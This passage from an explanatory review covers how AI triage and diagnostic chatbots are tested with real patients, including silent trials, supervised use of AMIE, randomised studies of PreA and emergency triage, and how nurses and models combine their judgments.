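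The interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one, counting an answer as accurate if the right diagnosis was among the first five suggestions. Whether the model followed the standard questions or its own made no significant difference.

This is better evidence about conversation than any vignette test provides, because the users had the symptoms themselves. But it measures diagnosis instead of triage, and only 1,228 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis to check against. That group leaves out people who recovered without seeing a clinician. Participants could also report a diagnosis at the start, and someone who already knows they have shingles may describe the rash differently from someone who doesn't.

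### What silent running can test

After testing a clinical tool on old records, developers usually introduce it to patient care in three steps. They first run it on current patients without using its output in care, then let a few clinicians or patients use it under supervision, and finally compare care with and without it in a randomised trial. Each step addresses some of the four differences between vignette tests and real use.

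| | Case mix | Information | Interaction | Reference standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Realistic if it includes every arrival | What the tool would receive in use | None | Still needed, though later outcomes can supply one |
| Supervised early use | Often narrow, because researchers pick safer patients | Realistic | Realistic, apart from the supervisor | Still needed |
| Randomised comparison | Depends on who can enrol | Realistic | Realistic | Unnecessary if the groups' outcomes are compared directly |

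In silent running, also called shadow mode, the tool processes new patients as they arrive, but staff do not see its output. *The silent trial* describes a model that detected blocked kidneys in infants. Its area under the curve was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than guessing, when it ran silently on new patients. A fixed set of test cases would not have exposed this drop. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the image format had changed. After the developers corrected for these changes, the area rose to between 0.85 and 0.91.

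Silent running restores the real case mix only if the study doesn't filter the patients. In *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* (Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT scored 138 patients in Riyadh after physicians had triaged them, but the study excluded anyone who needed immediate resuscitation. It therefore couldn't test the most urgent level, and neither could the live studies in Chengdu and Hong Kong.

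A silent trial also can't show what staff would do with the output. *High Time for Pathology AI* makes this point about workload and reporting times, and it applies to a nurse's triage decision too. A chatbot can't interview a patient silently. It could listen to a nurse's interview, but then the nurse would be choosing the questions. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a review that found no formal guidance on how to run silent trials in healthcare.

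### A supervised chatbot in a Boston clinic

The DECIDE-AI guideline, published in 2022, covers how to report early, supervised use of AI tools. Researchers who follow it describe how clinicians used the tool, what errors occurred and what harm could have followed, which an accuracy figure would leave out.

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) ran a study of this kind, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, but reported it under a different guideline, TRIPOD-LLM. They tested AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text, with people who had booked an urgent appointment at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred patients completed a chat up to five days before their visit. AMIE asked about the problem, then offered possible diagnoses for patients to discuss with the clinician, who received the transcript and a summary.

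A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen, with instructions to stop it for any of four reasons:

- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or others;
- significant distress caused by the chat;
- potential for clinical harm;
- a request from the patient to stop.

Nobody had to stop a chat. This is encouraging, but the rate of problems could still be fairly high. If 3% of such chats warranted a stop, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

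The supervisors did step in with remarks to three patients, and two of these remarks concerned triage. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third remark corrected AMIE's error in treating a past operation as upcoming. A chatbot used at home has no physician to ask the extra question, so the absence of stops should not be taken to mean that AMIE left no gaps.

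A clinician also saw 98 of the 100 patients. The other two missed their appointments, and their charts showed no resulting harm. Eight weeks later, reviewers used the charts to determine a final diagnosis for each of the 98. It was AMIE's first suggestion in 56% of cases, among its first three in 75% and somewhere on its list in 90%. Evaluators who did not know who had written each management plan rated AMIE's and the clinicians' plans similarly safe and appropriate, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective.

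The study can't show whether AMIE recognises emergencies, because clinic staff had already decided that none of these patients needed emergency care. The participants were also younger than the clinic's usual patients, and had to use a computer instead of a phone. Brodeur and colleagues had to exclude two people during the chat because they wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on their appointment, so a model given only the booked complaint would have triaged the wrong problem.

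AMIE could not see or hear patients. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* calls this a fundamental constraint and presents a version that consults by video. In the Boston study, the visit with the clinician made up for what the chat missed.

### Randomised comparisons with patients

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomised 2,069 patients and carers at two hospitals in western China. Before seeing a specialist, a third used a chatbot called PreA by themselves, a third used it with staff help, and a third did not use it. PreA took a history in about three and a half minutes and wrote the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and tests. Every patient then saw a specialist.

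Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who had not. The specialists spent about 0.18 minutes longer reading PreA's reports than the control reports, so the net saving was about 1.1 minutes per patient. Patients found communication easier, and specialists rated the coordination of care much higher. Staff help made no significant difference.

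The control reports gave only the patient's age and sex. The trial therefore shows that specialists benefit from having a history in advance, but a paper questionnaire might have provided some of that benefit. The trial's main outcomes were time and ratings, and a shorter consultation isn't necessarily safer.

Ratings are a poor substitute for outcomes. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain chatbot with one that used the same model but guided people through preparing for a doctor's visit. Users felt prepared after 73.8% of the guided conversations and 57.0% of the plain ones, and clinicians also rated the guided ones more comprehensive. But users' and clinicians' ratings of the same conversations were not significantly correlated, so user satisfaction is weak evidence that a conversation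 was good.

One emergency department trial does report deaths. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, Boğa (2026) randomised 18,000 adults at a hospital in Istanbul to AI-supported triage, ESI or the Manchester system. The odds of dying in the department were 0.39 times as high with AI as with the Manchester system (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47).

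That result is hard to believe. If the interval comes from a simple comparison of two groups of 6,000, its width implies roughly 370 deaths in the Manchester group, about 6% of patients. In the Copenhagen trial, only about 3.4% of patients had died even after 30 days. An effect this large, reported by a single author from one hospital, needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Even a correct recommendation helps only if the patient acts on it. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review, reports under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and no serious adverse events attributed to the tools. But in one of its studies, 53% of the patients whom the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have been over-triaged or gone elsewhere, and others may have ignored good advice. A vignette score would count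 every correct recommendation as a success, whether or not the patient followed it. A large trial that followed patients' health could better measure whether the advice helped, and Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a national one with the American provider Included Health.

### Nurse and model together

In hospital, a nurse stands between the model's advice and the patient. Whether the pair does better than the nurse alone depends on what happens when they disagree. Suppose that, out of 1,000 patients, the nurse and the model would both be right about 600, only the nurse about 150, only the model about 120 and neither about 130. The nurse alone scores 75% and the model alone 72%. Let w be the chance that the nurse gives up a correct level for the model's wrong one, and r the chance that she corrects her own mistake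 after seeing the model's answer. Together they score

A = 0.60 + 0.15(1 − w) + 0.12r

(This assumes that they stay wrong when both start wrong.) The results cover a wide range:

| How the nurse responds | w | r | Score together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her own level | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| Always accepts the model's | 1 | 1 | 72% |
| Mostly knows when to switch | 0.1 | 0.6 | 80.7% |
| Switches at random half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 73.5% |
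| Mostly switches when she shouldn't | 0.5 | 0.1 | 68.7% |

The nurse and the model could do better together because they have different weaknesses. The nurse can overrule a suggestion when she has seen something the text lacks, as in the invented case of the 71-year-old man. Fatigue doesn't affect how a model checks numbers. The raters in the Gothenburg study often overlooked abnormal vital signs when they under-triaged urgent patients, and an alert might have caught some of these errors.

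A busy nurse may defer to the model, particularly when the patient's appearance worries her and she can't say why. She may also learn to ignore a model that raises too many false alarms. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites evidence that people and AI systems working together often do worse than the better of the two alone. A team is more likely to do better if the person is the stronger of the two, if the AI handles only part of the task, or if the person and the AI have been trained in each other's strengths and weaknesses. Explanations that contrast the possible answers reduced over-reliance on the AI but increased under-reliance.

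*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison from triage, found no gain in accuracy from adding nurses' predictions to a model's. Across 46,912 visits to six New York hospitals, triage nurses predicted whether each patient would be admitted and were right 81.6% of the time. A statistical model combined with a small language model was right 86.7% of the time, and 86.2% when the nurse's vote was added.

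The study doesn't rule out that nurses could improve the model's predictions. About 20% of these patients were admitted, so predicting that everyone would go home would have been right about 80% of the time. The model's inputs also included the nurse's ESI level and triage notes, so it already had much of what the nurse had noticed. Nover and colleagues combined the two predictions by majority vote. With one vote each, both seemingly had to predict admission for the combined prediction to be admission. If so, the nurse could overrule the model's prediction of admission but couldn't add a patient the model had missed.

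They also recorded only yes or no, so a simple vote can't take confidence into account. An earlier study they describe found that nurses did worse than a scoring tool overall but better when they were confident, and suggested letting confident nurses overrule the tool.

Nobody in the New York study saw the model's prediction before deciding, so the study can't measure w or r either. Tools that show nurses a suggestion are already in use. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* describes a tool used in nine Shanghai emergency departments that recommends a triage level from the vital signs and chief complaint, but the study surveyed nurses about their willingness to use it and didn't measure their triage decisions. *What if AI ran ER triage?* describes another tool, but it is a random forest, an older kind of statistical model, so its results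 don't transfer directly to language models.

To measure w and r, a hospital could ask nurses to record a triage level before the model's suggestion appears and again afterwards, then have reviewers judge the cases where the two differ. Comparing these nurses with a randomly chosen group who never see suggestions would show whether having to commit first changes how nurses triage. Nurses could also note briefly why they overruled the model. If "looks grey" or "daughter says he's not himself" came up often, the hospital would know which cues the model was missing.
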